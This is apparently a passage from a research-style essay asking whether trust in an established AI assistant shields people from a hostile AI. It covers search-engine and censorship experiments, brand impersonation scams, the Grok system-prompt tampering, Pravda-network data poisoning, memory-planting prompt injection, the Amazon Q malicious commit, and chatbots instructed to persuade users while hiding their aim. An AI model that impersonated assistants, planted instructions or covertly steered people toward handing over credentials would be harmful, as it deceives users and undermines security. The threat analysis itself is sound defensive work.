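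A durable belief can even make the newcomer's work easier. Nazi teaching was most effective where it agreed with existing prejudices, which Voigtländer and Voth take as a sign that people readily accept messages that confirm what they believe. A hostile AI could similarly use a technician's lifelong party loyalty by telling her that supporters of the other party are about to seize the servers and that she can stop them by handing over her password. Her loyalty would be her reason for helping, so the AI wouldn't need to weaken it.

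## How hard is it to move people from the AI assistant they already use?

ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so it is too early to know whether people will stay with an AI assistant for as long as they stay with a political party or a brand of coffee. Experiments with search engines and news sites give some idea of why people keep using a familiar digital service and what happens when somebody gets them to try another.

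### Paying people to try another search engine

Google has about 90% of the world's web search market, although its users can switch to a rival at any time. To find out why so few do, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tracked the searches of 1,461 Americans, 96% of whom used Google (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026).

The researchers required some of them to choose a default search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing. The researchers offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. When those who switched later had to choose without payment, 33% stayed with Bing. Most of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected, and more than half said they had got used to it. At that rate, Microsoft would pay about $30 for each user it kept.

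Another group received $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and the researchers then left them alone. Two months later, those who had accepted were still using Bing for 46% of their searches. Among those who hadn't gone back to Google, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate what Google's share of American desktop searches would be if various obstacles disappeared:

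| Obstacles removed | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Switching costs and inattention | 89.1% |
| Wrong beliefs about quality | 79.7% |
| All of these | 75.8% |

Most people would apparently choose Google even if they knew both Google and Bing well. Lack of experience with Bing explains much of the rest of Google's share. Removing all the obstacles reduces that share by 13 percentage points, more than the sum of the separate effects. This is because a typical user has Google as her default and also thinks it is better, so if only one of these changes, the other still keeps her there.

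In the model, switching takes negligible effort, but 34% of users never pay attention to the choice. Making Bing the default in every browser would therefore cut Google's share to about 50%, partly because many people would stay with a search engine they like less. Google's own default position prevents people from finding out that they might like Bing.

The participants were paid survey-takers using desktop computers, so switching may be harder for other people or on phones. Three of the five researchers have worked at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google.

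An AI assistant that people already use would probably benefit from the same inertia. But a newcomer may not have to be very good to keep the people it attracts. The researchers reversed the order of Bing's search results for some participants who had agreed to try it, which put the most relevant links at the bottom. These people gave Bing lower ratings, but its share of their searches fell by only about 3 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, but the true drop could also have been as large as 9 points.

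### Free news that few students wanted

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) describe an incumbent with much more power than Google. They gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool for getting round China's internet censorship. Only 55% of the students who received nothing else activated it, while 86% of students who won a free subscription to a video service activated that within a week. Even among active users of the censorship-avoidance tool, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news sites.

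Other students received the same tool and four months of encouragement. For the first two months, they got newsletters about foreign news sites and how their reporting differed from that of Chinese sites, but the newsletters had little effect. Chen and Yang then ran four quizzes that students could answer by looking at the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition, and paid $2.50 for each correct answer.

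Students who could earn at most $10 from the quizzes were still reading the site more than a year after the quizzes ended. Reading time rose by an average of only 3.4 minutes a week among everyone who received encouragement and the tool, including those who never activated it. But by the end, these students' trust in China's central government was 21% lower than that of students who had not seen the foreign news. When the free access ran out, about 23% of them paid to renew it.

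The students' new beliefs lasted while they could keep reading, and they lost their free access only just before the final survey. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the effect of a newcomer that keeps talking to people over a year than to the effect of one that speaks to them once.

The change did not always make them more accurate. They predicted that Shanghai's share index would end 2017 at 3,046, about 317 points below other students' forecast. It closed at 3,307, so the other students were much closer.

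Both experiments suggest that an incumbent can make people less inclined to look elsewhere without making them hard to move once they do. In the updating rule, fewer messages from the newcomer get through, but *k* can still be high for those that do. Chen and Yang found larger changes among students who started with more favourable views of the government, though they tested so many subgroups that this result is uncertain.

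This gives a benign AI some protection, but it would also protect a hostile system that already had people's attention. The incumbent in the Chinese experiment was a censoring state, and its citizens' lack of interest in other sources helped keep them from learning what it had left out.

The protection also depends on nobody offering people a reason to try another assistant. If the 200 guards responded like the Google users, a $10 offer would get 116 of them to try a newcomer, and 38 would keep using it after two weeks. Guards with something important to protect might be more suspicious of the money. But a hostile system that needed only one password would not need any of them to keep using it for two weeks.

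A newcomer may still struggle to spread by word of mouth. When a student in the Beijing experiment learned about a censored event from foreign news, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang measured this only among roommates, so they may have missed some of the spread.

### ChatGPT's lead

ChatGPT has reached 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news report *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Whether its lead is shrinking depends on the measure used.

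The analytics company Similarweb estimates visits to assistants' websites. Its figures, as reported by Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data* and Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026), show a rapid fall in ChatGPT's share:

| Month | ChatGPT | Google's Gemini | Anthropic's Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 86% | 5% | – |
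| October 2025 | 71.8% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| January 2026 | 64.5% | 21.5% | 2.0% |
| September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |

ChatGPT's share has not declined steadily. It fell to 53.7% in April 2026 and then partly recovered, according to Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable*.

But monthly visits to ChatGPT's website rose slightly, from about 5.7 billion in January 2026 to 5.9 billion in September. Gemini and Claude together gained about 2.4 billion monthly visits from October 2025 to September 2026. ChatGPT is therefore like the developers who kept all their chips while the world's total grew. Its rivals may have attracted new users, or ChatGPT users who added a second assistant. Visit counts can't distinguish these people from those who switched completely.

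ChatGPT's lead looks much larger when phone apps are counted. The marketing agency Graphite used Similarweb data on websites and apps, and put ChatGPT's share at 81.4% for July to September 2026, with Claude at 6.8% and Gemini at 5%. Graphite counted 61 billion ChatGPT visits in September, about ten times the web figure. If both counts define a visit the same way, about nine in ten visits came through the app, where a person who opens it out of habit doesn't see a rival.

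A loyal ChatGPT user can still end up reading text from another company's AI without deciding to try it, since AI-written summaries now appear in 62% of American Google searches, according to the Russian report.

### What made people try a rival

A small assistant can gain an audience quickly. Claude's share of web visits nearly tripled in one month in the spring of 2026, from 2.2% to 6.02%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth*.

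Infobae links Claude's rise to two events. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads promoting Claude as ad-free, just as ChatGPT was starting to show ads to its free users. A few weeks later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's US App Store. The timing suggests these events helped, but it doesn't show how much each one mattered or how many of the new users had left ChatGPT.

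Gemini's growth coincided with the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, and Google could promote it through products that people already used. A large existing audience doesn't always lead to such growth. Microsoft includes Copilot in Windows and Office, but Copilot had only 1.5% of web visits in September 2026. That figure leaves out most of the places where people would use it.

A misaligned AI could try some of the same methods, such as advertising, taking a popular public stand or finding a distributor.

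A person's history with an assistant can discourage her from leaving, because a new one has no record of her projects or preferences. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites Engels's 2016 argument that people who can't take their data with them become locked in to a service. A tool that transferred past conversations would make switching much easier. It would help people leave a bad assistant, but it would also help a hostile assistant replace a good one. The transferred history would reveal to the hostile assistant what she worries about and whose advice she follows.

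### The protests over GPT-4o

The strongest evidence of attachment to an AI assistant is how users reacted when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed it for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, with about two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were again protesting, partly because they found the newer model cold.

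*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Few of them wrote about moving to another company's assistant. Lai suggests that many felt their companion could exist only on OpenAI's service, so leaving would not have brought it back. This attachment could be a serious obstacle for a newcomer, because someone who wants Rui won't be satisfied by a system that only answers questions better.

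But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who campaign to save a model are probably more attached to it than most users. Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months, which shows that the campaign lasted, but those posts also came from people using the campaign's hashtag.

Among users as a whole, though, OpenAI reported in *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* that only 0.1% still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT had a billion users at the time, that would be a million people. The figure probably understates how many people missed the model, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Still, almost everyone else was using whatever OpenAI had put in its place, much as many people in the search experiment kept the default they were given.

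Even intense loyalty to GPT-4o didn't ensure that these users would stay with OpenAI, because they were loyal to a model the company wanted to replace. A benign AI would face the same problem whenever it needed to change in an important way. Wu reports that OpenAI had already reversed one update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. If people had become attached partly because of the flattery, a safer model would have disappointed them, and a hostile AI could offer to bring the old manner back.

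### How attachment grows

Researchers have followed people's feelings about chatbots for weeks rather than years. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier projects that lasted three to twelve weeks. In one five-week project, researchers encouraged 89 people to talk with a chatbot socially and emotionally for at least ten minutes a day.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) reports that people who used AI socially and emotionally became more attached to it than a comparison group did. Their self-reported dependency did not rise significantly overall, although the heaviest users showed a larger increase in signs of withdrawal. Someone may therefore grow attached to an assistant and still be able to do without it.

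A larger experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and those who trusted it more also tended to be more dependent. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but not how much people used or trusted the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

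These results suggest an advantage for a benign AI that arrives early only if attachment to one assistant prevents attachment to another. To test that, researchers would have to offer attached users a friendly rival and see whether they bonded with it too. If a few weeks of conversation are enough to form a bond, an assistant that arrives later could also form one by talking with users for that long.

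### Using one assistant and believing another

Market share is a poor guide to loyalty when people keep using a service because they forgot to leave, as many did with Bing.

Trust can also shift while use stays the same. The Beijing students who read foreign news came to trust foreign outlets more and Chinese ones less, but Chinese news sites remained most students' main source of information. Someone counting only their visits might have concluded that they were unlikely to leave the domestic sites.

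The GPT-4o protests show the difference between use, loyalty and trust. The protesters used ChatGPT and were loyal to one of its models, but some no longer trusted OpenAI. One wrote that withdrawing the model was a "really great way to lose our trust forever". Restoring GPT-4o could give such users a reason to keep using ChatGPT without restoring their trust in the company.

A benign AI could therefore remain the assistant most people use every day and still not be the one they listen to on a critical decision. Suppose a technician asks her usual assistant for help ninety-nine times a week, but asks a newcomer once because a colleague says it knows more about security. If she trusts the newcomer when it tells her to open a server, relying on her usual assistant the other ninety-nine times won't protect her. The usual assistant's records would still show a regular and apparently satisfied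 user.

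## Can a hostile system pose as the AI that people trust?

The newcomer in that example needed a colleague's recommendation, but a hostile system could do without one if the technician believed it was her usual assistant. She trusts that assistant because of what it has done for her, but she recognises it by its name, logo, voice or way of writing. An attacker can copy all of these without having the assistant itself.

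The case that impersonation undermines pre-emption has four steps:

1. People can't inspect the system that answers them, so they recognise an AI by outward signs.
2. Copying the signs is much cheaper than earning the trust.
3. Each year of good service makes people readier to act on whatever carries the signs.
4. So the more trust a benign AI has won, the more a hostile one gains by passing for it.

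An impostor that fooled one in ten thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would deceive 120,000 people. That rate is an assumption for illustration.

The 200 guards matter most, and at the same rate there is only a 2% chance that even one of them would be among those 120,000 people. An attacker who wants a guard's password would have to approach the guards individually. If using a trusted name raised each guard's chance of giving in from 1% to 2%, the chance that at least one of the 200 would give in would rise from 87% to 98%.

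### Many names or one

Spreading trust over many assistants is safer than concentrating it in one only if copying each additional assistant takes significant extra work. If ten assistants had 120 million users each, an impostor that copied one of them would deceive 12,000 people at the assumed rate, but it could still deceive 120,000 by copying all ten.

Posing as several AI tools seems to take little more effort than posing as one. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes criminals who circulated the same malicious program under names that imitated GPT-5.5, Claude Code, Kimi and several other AI tools.

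Impostors use the best-known name most. The security company Kaspersky (2026) detected more than 92,000 attacks disguised as AI services between January and early May. Fake ChatGPT applications made up 49% of them, and Claude and Gemini 18% each. Claude's share is surprisingly large, because Gemini's website had more than ten times as many visits in January. Attackers may care about who uses an assistant as well as how many people do. Microsoft found that 56% of the targets in one campaign that used Claude's name were in information technology.

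### What impostors have done so far

In December 2025, OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* described two browser extensions, downloaded more than 900,000 times, that copied a legitimate product for chatting with popular AI models beside any web page. The copies worked, so users had little reason to be suspicious. But the extensions also collected users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and the addresses of the pages they visited, and sent both to the operators.

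One of the two extensions carried Google's "Featured" badge, and still had it the day after OX Security reported both to Google. Both were gone from the store by late January, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026). Probably fewer than 900,000 people had their conversations copied, since the copying started only after a user agreed to share supposedly anonymous data.

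In May 2026, criminals posing as ChatGPT sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day to people in Switzerland, Austria and South Africa, asking them to update their payment details. In April, others posing as Anthropic told people at more than 2,000 organisations that their Claude accounts had broken the rules. Microsoft counted the people and organisations these campaigns targeted, so its figures are little evidence of how many people believed the messages.

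Some impostors exploit curiosity more than trust. Within hours of DeepSeek previewing its V4 model in April 2026, someone put a fake version on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The first known victim downloaded it about four hours later. DeepSeek had not published V4 on GitHub, so people who searched for it there found the fake. GitHub removed the fake after Microsoft reported it. Nobody had had time to learn to trust V4, though DeepSeek's name and logo probably helped the impostor.

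Criminals have also reached people through the genuine ChatGPT website. OpenAI let users build and publish their own versions of the chatbot there, and in September 2026 researchers found one called "Plus 5.6", which sounds like an official release. It told people that the normal service was limited, then sent them to another site that tricked them into installing malware.

The security firm Huntress investigated at least 40 incidents linked to this campaign and traced two infections to a fake chatbot of this kind, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Fake ChatGPT scam uses trusted websites to trick users into installing malware*. OpenAI had removed the first one by 25 September, and researchers found a second one two days later. Digital Trends' *A fake ChatGPT model on the official website is tricking users* reports that OpenAI will withdraw these customised chatbots altogether by December.

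Malwarebytes' *Attack of the clones* (2025) notes that unofficial ChatGPT apps range from spyware to harmless products that connect to a genuine AI model, so copying an AI's name isn't always an attack.

In all these cases, the criminals wanted a download, a password, payment details or a copy of someone's conversations. The researchers who exposed the schemes did not describe a fake assistant that gave someone good advice for weeks before misleading them. A capable hostile AI might do that, and these cases are little evidence of how well it would work.

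### Telling the real assistant from a false one

The most direct experiment concerns Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. By 2019, outside developers had made more than 47,000 add-ons, called skills, which usually speak in Alexa's voice. Major, Huang and colleagues (2019) surveyed 237 people for *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* and found that 62% thought Amazon had programmed everything Alexa says.

The researchers then explained that outsiders make many of Alexa's skills and tested whether people could spot them. In one video, a skill the researchers had written appeared to switch on parental controls, which Alexa could not do by voice. Only 3% of people recognised it as an outsider's work. In another test, 89% mistook a fake message about the Wi-Fi connection for a real one from Alexa, although following its instructions would have reset the device. Some were sure they had heard the message before,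 but the researchers had invented it.

Experience with a genuine assistant didn't seem to help people recognise a false one. Among 41 people who had owned an Alexa device for at least a year and used it several times a day, 93% believed the Wi-Fi message. Only 22% of them recognised that a baseball skill came from an outsider, compared with 33% of all participants, though the group is small enough that this difference could be chance.

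The participants were watching and listening to clips, and might have been more careful with their own devices. Most of them (89%) also rightly believed that nobody could change an Amazon password by talking to Alexa, so a skill that offered to do this might have made them suspicious.

The experiment also suggests that people who think they are dealing with Amazon will extend whatever trust they have in Amazon to an unknown developer. Google's badge and ChatGPT's web address could have the same effect. However, Major and colleagues measured whether people knew who had made a skill, not how much they trusted it.

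Experiments on labels measure trust more directly, but they use general labels rather than the names of particular assistants. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated comments that were labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written or left unlabeled. Among the 415 people who identified their label correctly, average trust was 3.69 for the human label, 2.88 for the AI label and 2.71 for no label. The last two figures are not significantly different. An impostor would therefore gain little by claiming only to be an AI, and would need to use the name of one that people already rely on.

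Trust also depends on what the impostor writes. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports that labels shifted people's trust in health information by only about 0.15 points. Among texts labeled as AI-written, those written by a language model scored 3.78, while those written by humans scored 3.56. An impostor that wrote badly would therefore lose some of the benefit of a trusted name, but a hostile AI would presumably write well.

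A hostile system could also pick up a particular assistant's manner from old conversations. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), one language model continued a conversation that another had begun. The substitute took on some of the first model's style, especially at the beginning of its replies. The effect was generally weak when the next task was unrelated to the earlier conversation. The study compared texts and didn't test whether users would notice the substitution, but it suggests another use for the conversations that the false browser extensions collected.

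Language models can mislead people about who is writing. In an experiment described in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, judges choosing between GPT-4.5 and a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Posing as a familiar assistant is harder in one way, because users can compare the impostor with their earlier conversations, which the judges could not do.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the protests over GPT-4o as a furore over merely switching the model. The protests are evidence that some users notice a change of manner, but OpenAI had announced the change, so these users knew to look for a difference. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site that hides which model wrote each reply. The site asks visitors which reply they prefer and isn't a controlled experiment, so it can't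 settle whether they would have noticed the change unprompted.

### Banks, employers and officials

Criminals were posing as trusted parties long before anyone trusted an AI, so the chance to impersonate one may add little to the total risk. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the US consumer-protection agency, the FTC (2026). In testimony the same year, the FTC said that more than 1 million of the 3 million fraud reports it received involved impostors.

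The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) keeps separate figures, and PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives the totals. The two agencies' categories overlap, so their figures can't be added together.

| Losses that Americans reported for 2025 | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All fraud | About $16 billion | FTC |
| Impostors of every kind | $3.5 billion | FTC |
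| People posing as businesses | Nearly $1 billion | FTC |
| People posing as government | About $920 million | FTC |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | PPC Land |
| Business email compromise, in which criminals misuse or imitate a company's email | $3 billion | IC3 |
| Technical and customer support scams | $2.1 billion | IC3 |
| Crimes in which the complaint mentioned AI | $893 million | PPC Land |

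Complaints that mentioned AI account for about 4% of the total losses reported to the FBI, and these largely involve criminals who used AI to imitate people. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) mentions cloned voices, false identity documents and videos of victims' loved ones. The table has no category for criminals who pose as an AI assistant. A fake ChatGPT bill would presumably count as business impersonation, a category in which people who posed as banks caused the highest losses.

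The security firm Cofense analysed another fake ChatGPT bill in September 2026. ITPro's *Fake ChatGPT billing email targets work and home users* quotes the firm as saying that similar emails most often imitate Microsoft, Google and Adobe.

Another firm, Sophos, reviewed a year of its customers' cases up to June 2026 and found only 38 confirmed incidents involving AI, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware*. In 35 of them, criminals targeted AI products, their brands or related software. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* adds that in some cases the AI brand appeared only in the lure. In those cases, another familiar name might have worked as well.

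Criminals can also impersonate older institutions. Complaints to the FBI about people posing as government officials rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, according to MeriTalk (2026).

How much risk a new disguise adds depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose posing as a woman's bank would fool her 3% of the time and posing as her AI assistant would fool her 2% of the time. An attacker with a single attempt would pose as the bank, so her trust in the assistant would add nothing to the risk. If the attacker could try both, and the first attempt didn't make her more suspicious of the second, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 4.9%.

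On present figures, this counter-argument looks mostly right about ordinary fraud. But the figures cover only what criminals have done with the names of AI assistants so far, and people are still growing more reliant on those assistants.

### What people give an assistant and not a bank

People tell an assistant things they would never tell their bank. OX Security lists source code, business strategy and legal matters among the subjects the stolen conversations could have covered. Someone posing as a bank has to ask for such information, which may alarm the victim, but people volunteer it to a fake assistant. The impostor can then use it to pose convincingly as someone else, such as the victim's employer, and the result would appear in official figures as ordinary fraud.

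It is also harder to recognise when an assistant's request is out of character. The FTC and its partners run a campaign to teach people what a government office or business will "never ever" do. Such rules are practical because a bank deals with its customers in a limited number of ways. An assistant that helps with software, money and health could plausibly ask for almost anything. In the Alexa experiment, many of the people who explained why they believed a fake message said its content made sense for the device. Someone who uses an assistant all day also has no reason to find another message from it unusual.

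Constant use also makes checking seem a waste of time. Kaspersky researcher Sojun Ryu warned in Business Standard (2026) that as AI systems become more capable, people may skip verification for speed. People may also act on an assistant's advice even when they doubt it. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings about chatbot flattery, the sterner warning made people rate the chatbot's answers as worse but didn't reliably reduce its influence on them.

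The danger is greatest when people use their assistant to check everyone else. Suppose a caller claims to be an auditor and asks the technician for access. She would give in 1% of the time on her own, 0.2% of the time if she first asked an honest assistant, and 10% of the time if she first asked an impostor working with the caller. With these invented numbers, asking makes her safer as long as the chance that her assistant is fake is below about 8%.

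For most users, the real chance is probably far lower than that, so a trusted AI could prevent more impersonation than it attracts. The technician can't rely on the average, because an attacker who targets her specifically will put more effort into the disguise. She would need a way to confirm which system she was talking to, and even the genuine one could be passing on a message from someone who had tampered with it.

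## Can a trusted AI be made to carry someone else's message?

The approvers at Bybit relied on genuine software that thieves had altered, and an AI assistant can fail its users in the same way. A technician might confirm that she is talking to her real assistant, with its usual name, web address and record of past conversations, and still get advice that an outsider chose. The outsider then benefits from the trust the assistant earned, without having to build a fake assistant.

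Outsiders can influence a genuine assistant through its operator's instructions, the documents it reads, its stored memory of each user, or the software it is built from. They often use prompt injection, planting instructions in material the assistant reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user or operator.

### A few hours of Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and people on the social network X can ask it questions in public. On 14 May 2025, it began adding comments about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok for a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

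xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that whoever made the change had got round its review process, and that it had since reversed the change. It promised checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review, and it began publishing the prompts so that anyone could inspect them, as IT-Online reported. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

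If xAI's account is right, this was an outsider's message only in the sense that the company hadn't approved it. But it shows how much one person with access can do. People noticed within hours because the comments turned up in answers about baseball. If they had appeared only in answers about South Africa, they would have looked more like an ordinary opinion, and the change might have lasted longer.

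### Articles that few people read

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project had warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

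In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether this worked. They asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

A later academic test found a much lower rate. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each one several times from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the network's sites in 34 answers, but only four of those used the site to support a false claim. About ten presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports", which could still suggest to readers that it was seriously disputed.

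The two tests used different questions and only some of the same chatbots, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. In November 2025, UTS (2025) described a quick check in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories, but this is a very small sample.

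Alyukov and colleagues think the remaining citations came from "data voids", subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Fourteen of the 34 citations were in answers to NewsGuard's very specific questions, and the other 20 were in answers to equally narrow questions the researchers wrote. When the chatbots searched for these details, they found little except the network's own articles.

I think this is less reassuring than it sounds, because an outsider can choose a subject that nobody else covers. The legal and security site Lawfare argues that some failures are accidental and others result from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids. Millions of articles may do little to mislead an assistant about the war in Ukraine, which journalists cover every day,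 but a handful of pages might mislead it about whether an obscure contractor has permission to service a technician's servers.

### Instructions planted in memory

Many assistants now store facts about their users and draw on them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to add to these memories without users' knowledge. The companies' websites had a button that asked an assistant to summarise the page. Clicking it also gave the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future.

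Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. These are counts of attempts, not of people misled. How well the instructions worked varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some effects that people had reported earlier.

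The effect of persuasion fades, so other persuaders have to keep coming back. A planted memory could avoid this, because a line in an assistant's memory doesn't fade and the assistant may act on it whenever the subject comes up. The outsider needs only one click from the user to plant it and doesn't have to contact her again.

It could also benefit people the company never intended to help. Microsoft warns that if an assistant treats a website as authoritative, it may give extra weight to comments strangers have left there.

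### An outsider's code in an official release

In July 2025, someone added malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers, and Amazon's cloud company AWS included the code in an official release. The code contained instructions for the assistant to delete customers' data. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that the release came out on 17 July, and that AWS learned of the problem from security researchers six days later and released a corrected version the next day.

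The intruder's code didn't run because it contained a syntax error, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). AWS said that no customers lost data, McLaughlin reported in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*. The intruder's mistake therefore protected the customers. Checking names more carefully would not have helped them, because they had installed the genuine product from its maker.

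This outsider wanted to command the assistant, not to persuade anyone. But someone who can add a command to an assistant's software could presumably add advice too.

### How far people follow a steered assistant

None of these cases shows how many people acted on what an outsider had planted. Experiments in which researchers steered the assistant give a better idea. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be the sponsored ones, so these were no better on average than the others.

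People then chose between keeping their book and taking $1. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, people chose again.

| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books | Change in share keeping the book, after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
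| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Using a chatbot made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books until the researchers told it to persuade. A chatbot that hid its aim was less persuasive, but people still chose the sponsored books about 14 percentage points more often than when the chatbot only showed them first.

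Only 22% of people who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and only 15% of those who talked with the one that hid its aim did. People who noticed the open persuasion usually knew which books the chatbot had promoted.

The chatbots rarely invented facts. They wrote at length about the sponsored books, and briefly and with caveats about the others. Users were more likely to end up with a sponsored book when the chatbot said less about the other books and added more caveats. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the users' choices. But it suggests that a user could check every statement her assistant made and still not notice that it was steering her.

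Choosing a cheap book with an unfamiliar chatbot is very different from giving a password to one that has been reliable for years. The experiment could therefore overstate the danger for a technician, because she has more reason to be careful, or understate it, because she has more reason to trust her assistant.

*AI Watchdog* reports a smaller experiment in which 150 Americans planned a trip and prepared a presentation with an AI that manipulated them at set points. People who received no warnings followed 72% of its steered recommendations. Across all groups, warned or not, 80% of people never flagged a manipulative message. They were most likely to comply after flattery (77%) and least likely when the AI favoured a brand (29%). Their choices had no real consequences, which may have made them less careful.

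The same paper cites a British-led trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants talked with a chatbot for twenty minutes about health, careers or relationships. Up to 79% followed its advice, and the figure stayed above 60% when the stakes were high. The paper also cites an experiment by Werner and colleagues in which people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the option it promoted.

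### No false name to spot

A hijacked assistant is harder to detect than a false copy because its name, address and account are all genuine. Someone who suspects a fake ChatGPT app can delete it and go to the official website. But if the official assistant is passing on the outsider's message, going there exposes them to it.

The outsider also doesn't have to attract an audience, because people on X already use Grok to check whether posts are true, often with no other check beside the post. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that 84% had no Community Note, a correction written by other users of X. Grok typically replied in about a minute. Anyone who controlled its answers could mislead people who were trying to check the facts.

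But a fault that affects every user can be fixed for all of them at once. xAI restored Grok for everyone by reversing one change, whereas removing one fake assistant leaves the others running.

This could help the 200 guards considerably. Suppose they all use the same hijacked assistant, and the attacker tries them one at a time. Each guard has a 1% chance of giving in and a 1% chance of spotting the attempt and reporting it, and the provider fixes the assistant as soon as it receives a report. The attacker's chance of getting through falls from 87% without reporting to 49% with it. If each guard has a 10% chance of reporting, the attacker's chance falls to 9%.

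An attacker who approached all the guards at once could succeed before anyone repaired the assistant. The guards would also have to report what they saw, and few people in the *AI Watchdog* experiment flagged anything, even though the researchers had asked them to.

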